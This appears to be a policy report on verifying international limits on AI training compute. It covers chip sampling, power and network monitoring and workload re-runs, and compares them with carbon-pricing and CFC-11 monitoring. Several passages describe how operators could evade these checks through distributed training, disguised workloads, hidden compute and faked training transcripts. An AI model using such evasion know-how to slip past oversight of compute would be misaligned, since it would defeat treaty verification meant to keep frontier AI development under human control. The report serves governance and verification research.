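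A per-run limit needs a rule for where a run ends. Otherwise a developer could train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, stop, and call the next 9 × 10^24 FLOP a new run. The treaty would have to require counting all the computation used to train a model, including the training of any earlier model it started from. Negotiators would also have to decide whether to count the computation used to generate its training data with other models.

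A limit on each firm's total compute use needs a rule for which firm a computation counts toward. Microsoft has run OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that this took up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. A limit on countries would avoid that question but would require a rule for counting computation on chips rented from abroad.

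An aggregate limit is easier to check in one way, because inspectors don't have to tell training from other work. They might not even have to measure FLOP. If the treaty counted every chip that was switched on as running at full speed, a country's total would depend only on how many chips it ran and for how long. A country with 1 million H100s and an allowance of 500,000 H100-years could run half of them all year or all of them for six months. This would be much like a cap on installed chips, except that the country could own any number of idle chips.

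### Who uses AI chips, and for what

Compute use is more directly related to the risk than chip production or installation is. An unused chip does no harm, and the same kind of chip can rank videos, forecast the weather or train a frontier model. Caps on production or installed chips restrict all of these uses together, whereas a cap on compute use can restrict frontier training alone and let existing chips continue other permitted work.

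Most chips probably do something other than frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers had at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
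| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million chips. That is 38% of the chips running at the time if installation takes one quarter, and 51% if it takes two. Epoch AI tentatively concluded that the share was below half, which is roughly in line with these figures.

Even these companies' parent firms use many chips for other things. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and businesses that use Google's own models. Outside analysts thought that in mid-2025 Meta split its chips about equally between frontier AI and recommending posts and ads.

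OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development and serving its users. In 2024 a larger share went to research and development, and most of that was for experiments rather than the final training runs that produce new models. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. A per-run limit would therefore directly affect only a small part of even a frontier developer's work. This means the limit would put little burden on everyone else, but it would also leave much AI work unrestricted.

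A treaty that caps compute use would need much better records than Epoch AI's figures, which describe the chips each developer could use, not the operations those chips performed. The estimate for OpenAI starts from the 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity that the company disclosed, and a separate estimate based on its cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The figure for Anthropic relies on a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors.

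### Shavit's scheme for checking training runs

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a scheme that later work on verification builds on. At random moments during training, software built into each chip would copy the model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) held in the chip's memory and record a hash, a short code that identifies the copy. The developer would keep a transcript of the training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

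When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the developer has to produce the transcript that led to it. The inspectors re-run parts of the transcript to check that it is genuine, and work out from it how much computation the run used. They also confirm the chip's serial number and look for signs of tampering.

Inspectors can detect a large training run by checking a sample of chips. Suppose the world has 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and someone finishes a run of 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. Shavit assumes that the chips work at full speed, so the run takes about 1,300 of them, or one in 7,800. If each chip records a hash every ten days on average, about 95% of those 1,300 will have recorded at least one by the end of the run. Inspectors who choose chips at random need to check about 19,000 a month to have a 90% chance of finding a chip that recorded a hash from the run.

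Shavit estimates that inspectors would have to check 232,000 chips a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. If the limit were lowered to 10^24 FLOP, a run at the limit would use a tenth as many chips, so inspectors would have to check ten times as many to find one. That would take about 2,300 inspectors. These estimates only cover runs of at least twice the limit, because a hash from early in a run doesn't prove that the developer exceeded it.

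The scheme is still a design. Many existing chips lack the security features it needs, and Shavit found no simple way for a chip to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Some chips would have to be exempt until somebody solved that problem.

### Declarations and inspectors

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors have to check both that declared work is what the operator claims and that the chips did no other work. The second check relies on compute accounting, which means adding up the compute used by the declared jobs and comparing the total with what the chips could have done.

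Take a data centre with 100,000 H100s. In 30 days it has 72 million chip-hours, which at 40% of peak speed is about 10^26 FLOP. The operator submits a list of jobs, with the chips and hours that each one used. If the list accounts for 98% of the chip-hours, the missing 2% could have performed

0.02 × 10^26 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

A gap of 2 × 10^24 FLOP is a fifth of a run of 10^25 FLOP, but twice the limit in the MIRI draft. Under a yearly total of 10^26 FLOP, the same gap would be an error of 2%, which negotiators could probably accept. Compute accounting suits high per-run limits and aggregate limits much better than low per-run limits. Baker and colleagues expect methods that observe chips from outside to work best where a fairly small amount of undeclared computation isn't a major concern.

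Inspectors who are counting chips could also watch for new cables, interview staff and confirm that some chips are switched off, but they can't see which program a working chip is running. *Article VII* of the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It* therefore includes a fallback. Where other methods don't give enough assurance, operators must power the chips off and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. This would work with today's technology, but the chips could no longer do the useful work that a use cap was supposed to protect.

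### Power and network readings

Sensors outside a chip could show what kind of work it is doing without revealing the code. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested only one chip, an Nvidia H200, with a probe clamped around its power supply. They recorded 17 AI models in training and in use, along with 25 other kinds of computing. From five seconds of current, their software could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, including for models it hadn't seen before. Some ways of disguising training reduced detection, but an additional test recovered most of the loss.

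Inspectors could instead record what permitted work looks like and flag anything else. They would review an operator's code once, measure the chips while it ran, and afterwards need only the measurements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggested this in 2024, and Kimpson (2026) tried it on one H200 with a small model in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. His monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the recordings of forbidden training. The monitor can fail if the original recordings are incomplete or the operator has corrupted them.

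The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If every chip in the 100,000-chip data centre did the same, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too little evidence to establish the true rate. Inspectors could also ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would trigger alarms on many chips at once. But nobody has tested this on a full data centre. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies whole buildings but uses simulated power readings.

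Measuring how much computation took place is harder than identifying its type. The energy used per operation depends on factors such as numerical precision. If an operation can use either one or two units of energy, a reading of 100 units could mean anything from 50 to 100 operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this range on Nvidia A100s in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. In the worst case, power readings alone couldn't rule out hidden work larger than the machine's whole declared capacity. With all the additional restrictions they considered, including re-runs of the declared work, the hidden work that couldn't be ruled out fell to about 6% of that capacity. A cap on total FLOP therefore can't rely on electricity meters alone.

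Slowing the connections between chips is another way to prevent large training runs. Chips training a model together constantly exchange updates, while a chip answering questions in text sends out very little data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Operators could do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. However, slow connections could also prevent permitted work with images and video.

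The size of the groups would have to match the limit. A group of 128 H100s running at 40% of peak speed performs 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP a year. It could pass the MIRI draft's limit in seven and a half months without any outside connection, but it would need more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

Inspectors could also keep a record of all data that enters or leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would compute a hash of all the traffic and give inspectors only the hashes. The operator would store the data. Later, inspectors would choose hashes at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The device wouldn't stop a hidden training run, but it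 should make the finished model hard to get out of the building. Nobody has built one yet, but the designers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

### Re-running samples and asking the chip

A complete declaration may still be false. To check it, inspectors could use a data centre that both sides trust, rerun a random sample of the declared jobs there, and see whether they get the same results. Repeating 1% of the work of 100,000 chips would take about 1,000 similar chips.

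When inspectors rerun a computation to check it, their results may not exactly match an honest operator's. Computers round off as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer, and a dishonest operator could hide changes among these differences. Cankaya (2026) showed in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that inference results can match to the last bit if inspectors know the chip model, the software and how many requests the chip was handling together, although a few methods of running compressed models still gave varying results. These tests covered only inference. For training, Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might fake records of a run that never took place, and they list better tests for such fakes as an unsolved problem.

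The chips could also provide evidence of how they are used. Nvidia already sells chips with a feature called Confidential Computing, which isolates a program and can prove which program is running. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), cloud companies offer the underlying technology but haven't built it into the services customers use to access Google's Gemini or the models on Amazon's Bedrock. The paper suggests they could do so within two to three years if the law required it. As with location checks, a treaty would need stronger protection against skilled government attackers.

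If existing chips proved too insecure, Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Attaching monitoring devices to existing servers would avoid that expense, but those devices also need development.

| Method | What inspectors would learn | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, cameras and interviews | Which chips are present and switched on | Ready, if governments allow access |
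| Power readings to identify work | Whether a chip is probably training | Tested on single chips |
| Power readings to measure work | A loose upper limit on hidden computation | Measured on A100s, weak alone |
| Bandwidth limits | Whether groups of chips can train together | Design that uses existing equipment |
| Traffic records | Whether data matches the declaration | Design |
| Re-running inference | Whether declared outputs are genuine | Worked in tests |
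| Re-running training | Whether a transcript is genuine | Research problem |
| Reports from the chip | Which program it ran | On sale, but not secure enough for a treaty |

Harack and colleagues' estimate of about five years of serious effort seems plausible given the 2026 tests, which are encouraging but small. Whistleblowers and staff interviews could give some assurance sooner. They are more useful when more people would have to know about a violation, which favours rules about very large runs.

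### Reinforcement learning and inference

A per-run limit was simpler when most of a model's training consisted of predicting text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from its successful attempts. Making the attempts is inference and can take more computation than the learning.

Suppose a model has 100 billion weights. By a common approximation, it needs two operations per weight to generate a token (a word or part of one) and six to learn from a token. It generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on the best tenth:

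- generating: 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP
- learning: 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

This run is within a limit of 10^24 FLOP if the treaty counts only the learning, but uses 2.6 times the limit if the treaty also counts the attempts. The treaty should count both, since the developer needs the attempts to improve the model.

Inspectors might have trouble finding practice attempts, because a chip generating them does much the same work as one serving customers. The two H200 studies recorded ordinary training, so they don't show whether power readings would help. Traffic records might help, since practice attempts, unlike answers to customers, don't have to leave the building.

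A per-run limit leaves a bigger gap by not covering inference after training. A finished model can often solve harder problems if it uses more computation on each one, and a developer with more chips can run more copies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that much of the danger may come from further training and inference with existing models.

An aggregate limit would cover inference, but it wouldn't distinguish useful services from dangerous ones. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents can perform about 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP a year. If a treaty limited OpenAI to 10^28 FLOP a year, the company could comply by serving fewer customers, with almost no change to its research. It could also use all 10^28 FLOP to train one model, 20 times as much as was used to train Grok 4. To prevent this, a treaty would need to limit the compute used to train any one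 model as well as the total.

### Training across many sites

Developers can divide a large run among many small data centres. Suppose 20 sites have 500 H100s each and train one model together for six months. Each site performs about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below a limit of 10^25, but together they perform about 6 × 10^25. Even if slow connections waste half of that, the run still uses three times the limit.

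Counting computation by model instead of by site solves the legal problem, and Shavit's sampling method solves part of the practical one. A run needs a certain number of chips, so inspectors who sample from all the world's chips have the same chance of detecting it whether it uses one site or many. But they can only sample chips that are on a list. A cap on use therefore needs nearly the same register as a cap on installed chips, including those at small sites, and inspectors must also check what the chips are doing.

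Strict monitoring of big data centres would also encourage cheats to use small ones. MIRI's *Summary*, a March 2026 account of the verification research, lists distributed training and better algorithms among the core challenges. The safest response would be to set the per-run limit well above what hidden chips could achieve, but a government that considers smaller runs dangerous couldn't accept that.

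### Better algorithms

Scher and colleagues assume that algorithms improve threefold each year. At that rate, a treaty would have to lower a limit of 10^25 FLOP 27-fold within three years to keep preventing the same models. The lower limit would raise the number of inspectors needed under Shavit's method from 232 to more than 6,000, even if the world added no chips. To rule out a violation in the 100,000-chip data centre, unexplained computation would have to be less than 0.4% of the month's total.

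Aggregate limits, stock caps and production caps also become less effective as algorithms improve, because the same hardware achieves more. A low per-run limit also eventually becomes unenforceable, because inspectors can't measure compute use accurately enough.

Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement is likely to keep a given AI capability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to supervise the newest and largest systems while governments prepare defences against what smaller developers will soon be able to build. If governments needed more time, they could restrict the manufacture of AI hardware, though this would be costly. Such a production cap would help a cap on compute use last longer, because inspectors would have fewer new chips to monitor.

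### Guarding the workload data

Checking workloads can expose more sensitive secrets than counting chips does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares the possible future sensitivity of AI code and models to that of nuclear weapons' locations. A country could reasonably fear that a rival would use inspectors, or the sensors they install, to spy on it.

Hashes and trusted data centres are meant to deal with this. Baker and colleagues describe a site where the inspecting side supplies and operates the computers, while the inspected side controls everything that leaves. The inspected side could bring in a model and its training records, and only a short answer would come out, such as whether the run stayed within the limit. Both sides would agree on the sensors' design and take some apart at random to look for hidden functions. Governments would have to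 build these sites and sensors before relying on them.

Until then, there is a trade-off between secrecy and accuracy. Power and network readings reveal little about a model, but a cheating operator can distort them more easily. Re-runs give much stronger evidence, but the operator has to hand over the model, the code and the data, even if only to a sealed room.

Some military data centres would probably remain closed to inspectors. Under an aggregate limit, the treaty could count their chips as if they ran at full speed all year. A closed site with 50,000 H100s would then use up 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP of its country's allowance, whatever it did. A per-run limit has no similar remedy, because at 40% of peak speed those chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about six days.

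## What does carbon pricing show about regulating producers or users?

Governments that want to limit carbon dioxide can regulate either the companies that supply coal, oil and gas or the power stations, factories and drivers that burn them. Economists call rules for suppliers upstream and rules for emitters downstream. The point of obligation is whoever must pay the tax or hand in permits. For AI, a cap on chip production is upstream, a cap on compute use is downstream, and a cap on installed chips lies in between.

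A government can tax each tonne of carbon dioxide or set up an emissions trading system, in which it issues a limited number of allowances and companies surrender one for every tonne. In both cases, it faces much the same choice between regulating suppliers and regulating emitters.

### When the choice makes no difference

Suppose a tonne of fuel costs $500 and emits 3 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the government charges $50 for each tonne emitted:

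- Upstream: the supplier pays the government $150 and sells the fuel for $500 + $150 = $650.
- Downstream: the user pays the supplier $500 and the government $150, which also comes to $650.

A user who burns one tonne less fuel saves $650, whether the carbon price is charged to suppliers or users. A cap also has the same effect at either stage. If there are 300 allowances, they cover 100 tonnes of fuel, whether suppliers need them to sell it or users need them to burn it.

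Metcalf and Weisbach (2009), in *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, argue for collecting the tax upstream because a given fuel emits the same amount of carbon wherever it burns, and because who sends the tax to the government doesn't determine who bears its cost. Mansur (2012), in *Upstream versus Downstream Implementation of Climate Policy*, shows that regulating upstream or downstream gives the same outcome even when one monopolist sells to another, as long as emissions per unit of fuel are fixed. This is called the "irrelevance result", a name that comes from a 1998 paper on where to fight the war on drugs.

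Regulating producers has the same effect as regulating users only if the rule covers all the fuel and suppliers pass on the cost. If a regulator held electricity prices down, for example, households would have no new reason to save power, even though the power company was paying for its emissions.

### What breaks the equivalence

The most obvious difference is the cost of administration. Along the American petrol chain, Mansur counts about 150 refineries, 390 major wholesale terminals, 105,000 petrol stations and 244 million vehicles. He compares stages by adding up two costs:

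**cost of regulating a stage = extra cost from missed ways to cut emissions + number of firms or users × cost of monitoring each**

If monitoring a refinery cost $1 million a year and monitoring a vehicle cost $20, monitoring all the refineries would cost $150 million a year and monitoring all the vehicles $4.9 billion. Regulating vehicles would make sense only if it uncovered savings worth more than the difference, but drivers have few ways to cut emissions other than burning less fuel.

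Moving further upstream doesn't always reduce the number of firms. The United States had almost 450,000 gas wells in 2007, although 500 operators produced more than 93% of the gas. It had 1,438 coal mines and 1,470 coal-fired generating units, so coal was about equally easy to regulate at either end of the supply chain. Metcalf and Weisbach choose the most convenient point for each fuel, which gives 2,084 taxpayers: 500 gas operators, 1,438 coal mines and 146 refineries. They estimate that adding importers and a few others would cover 80% of American emissions with fewer than 3,000 collection points.

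An upstream rule can also fail to reward buyers who reduce harm after the sale. American power stations cut sulphur dioxide partly by burning low-sulphur coal and partly by installing scrubbers, which remove the gas from the smoke. Mansur points out that a charge on the sulphur in coal would have rewarded only the switch to low-sulphur coal. A limit on AI chips has the same weakness, because a developer who trains models more safely gets no more chips than a careless one.

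Downstream systems usually exempt small emitters to reduce administrative costs. California's threshold for factories and power stations is 25,000 tonnes a year, according to ICAP, a partnership of governments with carbon markets. If allowances cost $50 a tonne, a plant that emits 26,000 tonnes would need $1.3 million worth under such a rule and a rival that emits 24,000 would need none, whereas a charge on fuel would affect both.

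Trade is another problem, because if only American refineries had to pay, foreign refineries could sell more petrol to American drivers, which would undo part of the reduction in emissions. This is called leakage. Mansur advises regulating the stage at which foreign suppliers are least able to expand, other things being equal.

Sellers can also rearrange deliveries without changing what they produce. When California charges for the emissions behind imported electricity, a company with a coal plant and a hydroelectric dam can sell the hydropower to California and the coal power to Nevada. California partly deals with this by applying a default emissions figure to imports from unspecified sources.

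Some fuel never becomes carbon dioxide in the air. Refineries turn part of their oil into asphalt, and a power station might capture its emissions and bury them. An upstream system has to exempt these uses or give credits for them, which requires somebody to check the claims.

Credits can increase emissions. Suppose a company would have emitted 100 tonnes without a credit scheme, but the regulator estimates 120. The company cuts its emissions to 95 and receives 25 credits for a real reduction of 5 tonnes. If it sells the credits to firms that then emit 25 tonnes more, total emissions rise by 20 tonnes. Companies whose emissions the regulator has overestimated also have the most to gain from joining.

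### Carbon markets in practice

When Metcalf and Weisbach wrote in 2009, no carbon pricing system was upstream. The European Union (EU) had started its Emissions Trading System in 2005 with power stations and large factories. Metcalf and Weisbach suggest that the EU may have wanted to leave out road transport, which already paid high fuel taxes.

The EU has since created a second system, ETS2, for road fuel, heating and small industry. It will be upstream, meaning that fuel suppliers will have to surrender the allowances rather than drivers and households, according to the European Commission's *About the ETS2*. The commission expected about 11,400 regulated companies and sites, according to Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency. About 7,000 are tax warehouses, where companies hold oil products before paying duty, and the rest are roughly 3,000 coal suppliers and 1,400 gas suppliers.

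California uses both approaches. Large factories and power stations are responsible for their own emissions, importers for emissions from electricity generated in other states, and fuel suppliers for emissions from transport and buildings. Fuel suppliers joined in 2015, two years after the programme began, according to IETA's *California ETS at a Glance* (2025).

| System | Who surrenders allowances or pays | Approximate number | Share of emissions |
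|---|---|---|---|
| First EU system | Power stations, factories, airlines and shipping companies | 10,000 | 40% of the EU's |
| ETS2, from 2028 | Fuel suppliers | 11,400 | Over a third of the EU's |
| California | Large emitters, electricity importers and fuel suppliers | 400 facilities | 80% of the state's |
| Metcalf and Weisbach's proposed tax | Coal mines, gas operators, refineries and importers | Under 3,000 | 80% of the United States' |

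California's figures come from the California Air Resources Board (2026), which runs the programme. The California Legislature gives a lower count of about 350 facilities.

The EU's upstream system, which covers suppliers of road and heating fuel, will regulate slightly more entities than its downstream one. But regulating these suppliers is still much less work than monitoring millions of cars and boilers. Because the system uses tax warehouses, many suppliers already keep the necessary records. Both the EU and California began with large emitters, which they could monitor individually, and then regulated fuel suppliers to cover the small ones.

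Mixed systems have to avoid charging for the same carbon twice. Suppose a gas company sells fuel that will emit 100,000 tonnes, and 40,000 of those tonnes come from a factory that surrenders its own allowances. If the gas company also surrenders allowances for everything it sells, together they surrender 140,000 allowances for 100,000 tonnes. The gas company therefore has to subtract its sales to the factory, so it must know which customers surrender their own allowances.

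The dispute over when ETS2 should start also shows that governments expect suppliers to pass on the cost. The EU moved the start from 2027 to 2028 in March 2026, according to ICAP's *EU Emissions Trading System for buildings and road transport ("EU ETS 2")*. In late November the prime ministers of Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia asked for a delay until 2030 and a new assessment of how the system would affect household purchasing power. Climate ministers from eight other countries, including Germany and Spain, opposed any delay. The Rio Times' *Why the EU Fuel Carbon Market Faces a Delay Fight* (2026) reports that the start date was still 1 January 2028 in early December. The European Parliament was due to vote on changes to the EU's carbon markets in the middle of that month, according to RMF24's *Porażka polskich europosłów w sprawie ETS2. Decydująca walka w grudniu*.

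### How many entities an AI treaty would regulate

The AI supply chain has far fewer participants than the fuel chain. The table combines figures from earlier sections:

| Stage | Approximate number | What they account for |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | 1 (ASML) | All such machines |
| Leading chip factories | Fewer than 20 | The most advanced AI chips |
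| HBM makers | 3 | Nearly all HBM, except Huawei's own |
| Large chip owners | 7 American companies | 78% of AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 |
| Large data centres | 86 catalogued sites | 44% of AI computing power |
| Developers of the largest models | 5 leading companies | 38–51% of the computing power running at the end of 2025 |

The number of developers a treaty would regulate depends on where it sets its limit. Several Chinese companies also train large models, so a treaty that covered every developer of such models would probably regulate between 10 and 20.

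The United States has about 1.7 million vehicles for every refinery, so nobody proposes to price carbon by monitoring exhaust pipes. AI has no such gap between the number of producers and the number of large users. Tracking seven chip owners is about as easy as tracking three memory makers, so the usual administrative argument for regulating upstream is much weaker for AI.

Mansur's formula assumes for simplicity that monitoring costs the same for every firm at every stage. For AI, the stages differ mostly in how hard each inspection is. Inspectors can count chips at a factory with existing methods, but they can't yet reliably check what 100,000 chips in a data centre are computing. Mansur notes that better technology could one day make it practical to regulate every vehicle, which would change the best point of obligation. Better workload checks could similarly change which stage an AI treaty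 should cap.

Small users would bring back the administrative problem. If the 3.4 million H100-equivalents without a named owner were in clusters of 1,000, inspectors would have 3,400 more sites to visit. Each site could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month, so a use cap set that low would need to cover them. A treaty could copy California by checking workloads at the largest data centres and relying on production limits for everyone else.

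Leakage is a stronger reason to regulate AI upstream. A country outside the treaty could build data centres fairly quickly, as Malaysia has, but it would struggle to build a leading-edge chip factory. If members capped only compute use, developers could move their training to non-members. But non-members would have few other chip suppliers if members controlled the factories and refused to export. China is the main exception, because it already makes its own AI chips.

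### Chips compared with fuel

An upstream carbon charge works because the amount of fuel sold is a good measure of the harm. A tonne of diesel emits about 3.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide whether it is burned in a truck, a tractor or a generator. An H100's computation in a year, however, can range from zero, if the chip is unused, to a theoretical maximum of 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP, if it runs at full 8-bit speed all year.

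Even the same amount of computation can do very different things. One chip could spend a year training a medical model while an identical chip helped with a prohibited training run. Suppose the world makes 1 million AI chips a year, of which 100,000 go to runs that a treaty wants to prevent and 900,000 go to everything else. The treaty then halves production:

| Who loses chips | Chips for prohibited runs | Chips for other uses |
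|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no cap) | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Everyone equally | 50,000 | 450,000 |
| Only the users who can't outbid frontier developers | 100,000 | 400,000 |

Halving the supply of diesel halves the emissions from diesel no matter who buys it. But if frontier developers outbid everyone else for chips, a cut of 500,000 chips falls entirely on hospitals, universities and smaller companies, and leaves as many chips as before for prohibited runs.

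Fertiliser is a closer comparison to AI chips than fuel is. Nitrogen fertiliser makes farm soils release nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas, but the amount depends on the soil, the irrigation and how the farmer works the land. Metcalf and Weisbach note that a charge per tonne of fertiliser could be right only on average. It would also miss most nitrous oxide emissions, since artificial fertiliser causes only about 20% of them, and farmers might switch to manure, which releases the gas too. A cap on AI chips would similarly penalise harmless users and encourage developers to look for substitutes, such as gaming cards or better algorithms.

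How much this matters depends on the treaty's aim. If governments want to slow AI as a whole, including inference, the number of chips is a reasonable measure because nearly every AI chip adds to the total they want to limit, though it is a worse measure than fuel is for carbon. If governments want to stop only the largest training runs, most of the chips they restrict would never have been used for one.

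### Exempting permitted uses

A treaty could try to separate good uses from bad ones with exemptions. ETS2 similarly doesn't normally cover fuel used on farms, so suppliers apply a "scope factor", the share of their fuel that goes to covered uses. If a supplier sells fuel that will emit 10,000 tonnes and a quarter goes to farms, the scope factor is 0.75 and the supplier surrenders 7,500 allowances.

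An AI treaty could exempt chips for approved medical research or weather forecasting from its production cap. Inspectors would then have to confirm that each exempt chip reached the approved user and did only approved work for as long as it lasted.

The last condition is the hardest. Asphalt in a road is unlikely to be burned later, but a chip can switch from a medical model to a prohibited training run in minutes. If a government exempted 100,000 H100s for medical research, diverting them all for a month would provide enough compute for ten training runs of 10^25 FLOP. Diverting just 1% of them for a year would be enough for one.

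A one-time inspection when the chips arrive therefore wouldn't be enough. Exemptions would need much the same workload checks as a use cap, though only for the exempt chips. Checking only those chips could save a lot of work if a treaty exempted 5% of chips, but very little if it exempted 90%. In a comment on *Upstream versus Downstream Implementation of Climate Policy*, Williams (2012) makes the related point that if regulators can't measure a firm's carbon emissions accurately, regulation will be inefficient whether they use credits, permits or a tax.

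The treaty could put more of the burden of proof on owners by counting every chip in full and giving a credit only after the owner proved that the chip had done permitted work all year. Metcalf and Weisbach suggest a similar rule for imported goods, with a standard charge based on average emissions unless a company proves that its own are lower. An owner that wanted to keep its workloads secret could give up the credit. But if each credit let a factory make another chip, false claims would undermine the cap, as they would under a scrappage quota.

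An exemption would be easier to check if exempt chips differed physically from ordinary ones. Many governments add dye to lightly taxed farm diesel, so an inspector can recognise it in a car's fuel tank without following every delivery. An AI treaty could exempt chips with permanently slow connections, which are poorly suited to large training runs. Inspectors could test samples at the factory, though they would have to make sure owners couldn't restore the fast connections later. The exemption wouldn't help a hospital that needed thousands of closely connected chips to train a large medical model.

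## Could independent measurement reveal what the official counts miss?

Most of the records described so far would come from factories, chip owners and governments. The Montreal Protocol relies on similar records, and in the 2010s they were badly wrong about CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam. Scientists discovered this by measuring CFC-11 in the air. This is an example of outcome-based verification, in which inspectors measure what a treaty is supposed to change and infer whether countries have obeyed it.

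### The slowdown in CFC-11's decline

Countries had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006, and the Montreal Protocol's final deadline for ending it passed in 2010. After that, only leaks from old foam and equipment should have added CFC-11 to the air. As less remained to leak, the concentration should have fallen faster.

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 was falling more slowly than before. They used air that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) samples at 12 remote sites. About once a week, when the wind brings clean air, staff at each site fill a pair of flasks and send them to a laboratory in Colorado. The concentration fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.0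 part per trillion a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

To work out emissions from these figures, scientists need to know how quickly CFC-11 breaks down. Montzka told the Associated Press (2018) that nature removes about 2% of it from the air each year, which corresponds to an average lifetime of about 50 years. The calculation is then

**emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount in the air ÷ lifetime**

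Suppose the air contains 5 million tonnes of CFC-11. Its lifetime is 50 years, so 100,000 tonnes break down each year. If the total falls by 50,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have replaced the other 50,000. If it falls by only 35,000 tonnes, emissions must have been 65,000.

Scientists don't know the lifetime exactly, but this uncertainty affects estimates of the change in emissions less than estimates of their level. If the lifetime in the example is 60 years, emissions are about 33,000 tonnes in the first case and 48,000 in the second. Both figures are lower, but the increase is still 15,000 tonnes.

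Montzka and his co-authors estimated that real emissions rose from about 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. Varying the assumed lifetime from 43 to 67 years added only 1,500 tonnes to that uncertainty.

### Ruling out the weather and the banks

Changes in the weather could also have slowed the decline. CFC-11 breaks down in the stratosphere, so if less of it rises that high, more stays in the air even if emissions don't change. The researchers simulated the atmosphere with real wind data and found that winds might explain up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. But when they kept emissions constant, the simulated concentration fell faster than the real one.

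The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres was further evidence. Most CFC-11 comes from the Northern Hemisphere and takes about a year to mix into the Southern, so a larger difference usually means higher recent emissions. The difference grew by about 50% after 2012, which none of the simulations with constant emissions reproduced.

The Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, which receives air from eastern Asia in autumn, also provided a clue. After 2012, its CFC-11 readings began to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases from that region.

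The extra CFC-11 could still have come from the banks, which held about 1.42 million tonnes in 2008, mostly in foam. Emissions of 54,000 tonnes a year were equivalent to 3.8% of that. If nobody had made any more, the banks would have shrunk to under 1 million tonnes by 2016, and about 7% would have had to leak each year to release 67,000 tonnes.

Montzka and colleagues thought such an increase in the leakage rate was unlikely. Demolishing old buildings releases CFC-11 from foam, but the team expected this to happen first in rich countries, and American emissions had fallen between 2008 and 2014. Factories can also make CFC-11 by accident while producing other chemicals, but probably not much. The team concluded that somebody was making CFC-11 and not reporting it.

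Lickley and her co-authors later estimated that the banks were larger than this. Larger banks would leak more each year, which helps explain the high emissions before 2012. But leaks from a bank that nobody refills should decline over time, so a larger bank doesn't easily explain a sudden rise.

### Tracing the emissions to eastern China

Remote stations measure the world's total emissions well because the air that reaches them is well mixed, but the mixing also makes it hard to tell where a gas came from. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used stations closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan.

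CFC-11 readings at these stations jumped when polluted air passed over, and the spikes grew after 2012, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Readings from stations in Europe, North America and Australia were consistent with falling emissions in those regions. The researchers used computer models of the wind to work out where the polluted air had been and which pattern of emissions best fitted the readings. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, 40% to 60% of the global increase.

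The stations couldn't show what the CFC-11 was for. The New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already investigated on the ground and reported that Chinese manufacturers were using it to make foam.

China inspected factories in late 2018 and 2019 and closed some illegal plants. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* credits the scientific studies and the investigations with prompting this crackdown.

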